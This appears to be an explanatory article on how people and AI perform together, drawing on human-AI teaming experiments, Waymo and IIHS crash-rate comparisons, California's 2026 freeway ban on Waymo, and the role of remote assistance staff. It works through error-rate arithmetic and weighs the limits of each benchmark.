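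Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below. The last column shows how often the person, the AI or both would be right if their errors were independent.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
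|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

People got most of the available benefit in the bird task. In the review task, the pair could in principle have done much better than the AI alone, but scored four points lower because people could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference overall across the experiments.

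Newer AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI and extracted the data from 420 papers. Pairs of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only an association. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

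These experiments resemble driver warnings more than automatic emergency braking (AEB). In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a driver does after a warning. With AEB, the car acts last. A driver with AEB outperforms a driver without it, and trivially outperforms AEB alone, which cannot drive a car. It is harder to determine whether a person improves the performance of a car that can already drive itself.

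### Should the person or the AI look first?

*Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports an experiment on a task closer to driving, in which people had to recognise objects in road traffic under time pressure. Some worked without help. In the "AI first" condition, the AI marked the objects and the person checked them. In the "human first" condition, the person judged first, and the AI prompted them to reconsider if it disagreed. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

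| Time limit | Human only | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 6 seconds | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| 8 seconds | 15% | 19% | 28% |
| 10 seconds | 38% | 18% | 30% |

Unaided people did best at six and eight seconds, and AI first did best at ten. Söffker and Shyshova suggest that too much time can make people less accurate, but it is hard to see why two extra seconds would more than double their errors. Without that odd result at ten seconds, unaided people would have beaten both kinds of teamwork.

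The paper's summary table gives average errors of 19.8% for human first and 30.1% for AI first, the reverse of the results by time limit. It appears to have the two labels swapped. The raw counts confirm that AI first was the better order:

| Result | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI agreed and were right | 2,213 | 1,666 |
| Human and AI agreed and were wrong | 295 | 314 |
| Human's correction was right | 496 | 468 |
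| Human's correction was wrong | 386 | 199 |
| AI's correction was right | None possible | 169 |
| AI's correction was wrong | None possible | 574 |
| Total wrong, out of 3,390 | 681 (20.1%) | 1,087 (32.1%) |

The human-first approach did badly mainly because the AI's corrections were wrong in 574 of 743 cases (77%). People may have given up good answers when the AI disagreed.

### Did checking the AI help?

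Söffker and Shyshova conclude that the AI alone beat every arrangement involving a person, with an error rate of 11.3%. That figure is 100% minus the AI's mean average precision of 88.7%, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. It does not measure the share of answers the AI got wrong in the experiment, which could be higher or lower than 11.3%.

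The AI-first counts give a better estimate of how often the AI was wrong. It must have been wrong in the 295 cases where the person accepted a wrong mark and the 496 where the person corrected one, a total of 791 out of 3,390, or 23.3%. The true figure could be as high as 34.7% if all 386 wrong corrections replaced one wrong answer with another.

After people checked the marks, 20.1% of the answers were wrong. Checking therefore seems to have reduced errors by at least 3.2 percentage points, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. This assumes that a "correction by human" always means the person changed the AI's mark.

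Even then, people only just came out ahead, since 56% of their corrections were right and they needed more than half. Suppose that every wrong correction spoiled a correct mark. People then fixed 63% of the AI's mistakes and spoiled 15% of its correct marks. If c is the share of mistakes they fix and w the share of correct answers they spoil, checking helps only when:

machine's error rate > w / (c + w)

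With these figures, people reduce the AI's error rate only if it is wrong more than 19% of the time. If it had really been wrong only 11.3% of the time, the same people would have raised the error rate to about 17%. This fits the meta-analysis, in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than they were.

The same formula shows why automatic emergency braking, where the machine checks the person, works so well. c is about 50% for crashes into the car ahead and w is apparently close to zero, so the system helps almost any driver.

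A driver supervising a good automated car has much less room for error. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, 72% of drivers avoided the object when the car failed without warning. If a car mishandled 1% of hazards and its driver rescued it from 72% of those failures, the two would outperform the car alone only if the driver spoiled fewer than about 0.7% of the manoeuvres the car would have got right.

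### How often driverless cars crash

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers is difficult because their crashes are reported differently. Companies had to report any physical contact to US regulators until June 2025, whereas human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police.

In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 driverless-car incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted the 22% of incidents rated "yes" or "maybe" as crashes, so doubtful cases counted against the driverless cars.

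The comparison covers only Waymo because no other company publishes its mileage. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The table compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways (motorways).

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
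|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer (60% to 75% fewer) |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer (68% to 89% fewer) |
| Hitting the car ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% fewer (63% to 98% fewer) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% fewer (65% fewer to 3% more) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% more (62% fewer to 269% more) |

The overall reduction is far too large to be due to chance, but the results for particular crash types are often based on only a few crashes, such as Waymo's three with cyclists. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Austin had 3% more crashes, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

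Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, more than five times as many. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than expected of human drivers, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The largest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes compared with the 404 expected. The improvement was smaller for rear-end collisions (88 compared with 169), probably because a car can do little to stop someone from driving into it.

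### How much depends on the benchmark

The two analyses found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, but their benchmarks for human drivers are very different. Waymo's is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about two and a half times the IIHS figure of 1.49.

Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and correcting the IIHS figure for this would raise it to about 2.2. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. This makes a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The IIHS figure there is 1.27, but it covers a much wider area that includes Oakland.

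Waymo's own injury rate also differs, from 0.67 in the company's analysis to 0.28 in the IIHS study, which left out minor incidents. Even if we compare the higher Waymo rate with the lower human one, Waymo's cars would have 55% fewer injury crashes. The choice of benchmark therefore heavily affects the size of the benefit, but not whether there is one.

Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because some of its cars have nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues accept this in the IIHS study, where 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. But empty cars cannot explain most of the benefit, because crashes of all severities also fell by 68%. Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and it points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

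Fatal crashes are too rare for either analysis to compare deaths reliably. Teoh and colleagues found none, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over the same distance. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six over 271 million miles, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

Both studies also use the average driver as their benchmark, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for estimating what happens when a robotaxi replaces typical driving, but it does not show that the robotaxi drives better than an attentive, sober person whose car has automatic emergency braking.

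The nearest available evidence comes from insurance claims. According to a study that Waymo cites, its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which typically have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that people in the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, a much smaller reduction than Waymo's. But a car's age is only a rough guide to whether it has automatic emergency braking, and people who own newer cars may drive differently.

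### What crash rates leave out

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", citing repeated entries into construction zones, including on 18 May.

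Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A crash rate would therefore not include them, although they endangered road workers. Both crash studies also exclude freeways, so they don't measure how safe Waymo's cars are there. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also paused freeway rides in its other markets, its second such halt of the year. California will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

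A driverless car with a low crash rate can still make mistakes that an ordinary driver would not, such as failing to respond correctly to a row of patrol cars slowing the traffic. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes many such problems to unexpected situations that the cars are not prepared for. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Counting such events would give a fuller picture than crash rates alone, but there is no equivalent count for human drivers, who also block ambulances and frighten cyclists.

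### The people behind a driverless car

Driverless cars still depend on people in remote assistance centres. When a Waymo car's software cannot interpret a scene, it can request information from one of them, and the software then selects the car's next action. Waymo said in a letter to Congress that its staff had never driven its cars remotely on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). It said some staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

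Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, or 340 miles of driving for every hour an agent works. No one could supervise that much driving the way a person in the driver's seat is supposed to. The job is possible only because the car handles nearly everything and sends a request when it needs help.

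Waymo's crash rates therefore measure the cars together with their remote staff. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) argues that regulators should judge the safety of the two together. A report from Senator Markey's office says that a car with nobody inside needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a person behind the wheel.

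Like Germany's technical supervisors, the agents do not have to watch the road continuously, a division of labour similar to the one that did well in the 2026 meta-analysis. But the car has to detect that it needs help, so it may not request help if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. The agents can also be wrong. techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) links a remote agent to an incident in Austin in which a Waymo drove past a school bus.

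### When sharing control works best

A person and a machine do best together when they make different mistakes and the person has enough time to step in. Even the six to ten seconds in the road-image experiment were not enough for people to correct the AI reliably.

The driver also has to know when the AI is unreliable. A driver who knows that the car may not detect stopped vehicles when it is travelling fast can take over as soon as a queue comes into view, before there is an emergency. If drivers know only that the car sometimes fails, they are more like the people judging hotel reviews, who had an adviser that was better at the task than they were but could not tell when to ignore it.

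The table compares the three main ways of sharing the driving.

| Arrangement | Evidence on crashes | Typical failure | When person and machine do best together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person drives; the machine warns or brakes | AEB prevents about half of crashes into the car ahead | The driver responds too late and the sensors also miss the hazard | The driver watches as if there were no system, and the car brakes only if the driver has not braked enough |
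| The machine drives; a person supervises or stands by | No convincing reduction from partial automation beyond AEB and lane keeping | The car fails silently while the driver looks away or waits for it to act | The driver knows the car's weak points and takes over before reaching them |
| The machine drives alone, with remote help | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers on city streets, according to Teoh and colleagues | The car misreads an unusual scene and does not ask for help | The car recognises the problem, stops safely and waits for an answer |

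The percentages in the table cannot be used to rank the arrangements. The AEB figure compares cars with and without the system for one type of crash, while the driverless figure compares Waymo with the average driver for all types.

### Comparisons nobody has made

Ranking a driver alone, AI alone and the two together would require comparing them on the same roads, in the same conditions and with the same definition of a crash. No published study appears to have done this. Studies of partial automation test for a benefit mainly on motorways, which studies of driverless vehicles exclude, so the two sets of results cover few of the same roads.

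Comparing the same automated car with and without a person in the driver's seat would be especially useful. Waymo has run its cars both ways, and 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened outside driverless operation. But Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless trips, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for supervised trips.

The IIHS data contain one weak sign that a supervising driver helps. Across all the companies, the automated car struck the other road user or object in 4 of 53 police-reportable crashes (8%) with a driver on board, and in 17 of 105 (16%) without one. An alert supervisor might well prevent crashes of this kind. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the companies drove in different places. A lower share could also mean that other drivers hit the supervised cars more often.

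Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised trips. This would allow a direct but imperfect comparison. Companies may use supervisors mainly where the software is new or the roads are unfamiliar, which would make supervision look less effective than it is. Professional test drivers may also be more attentive than ordinary owners, so a benefit from their supervision might not carry over to those owners.
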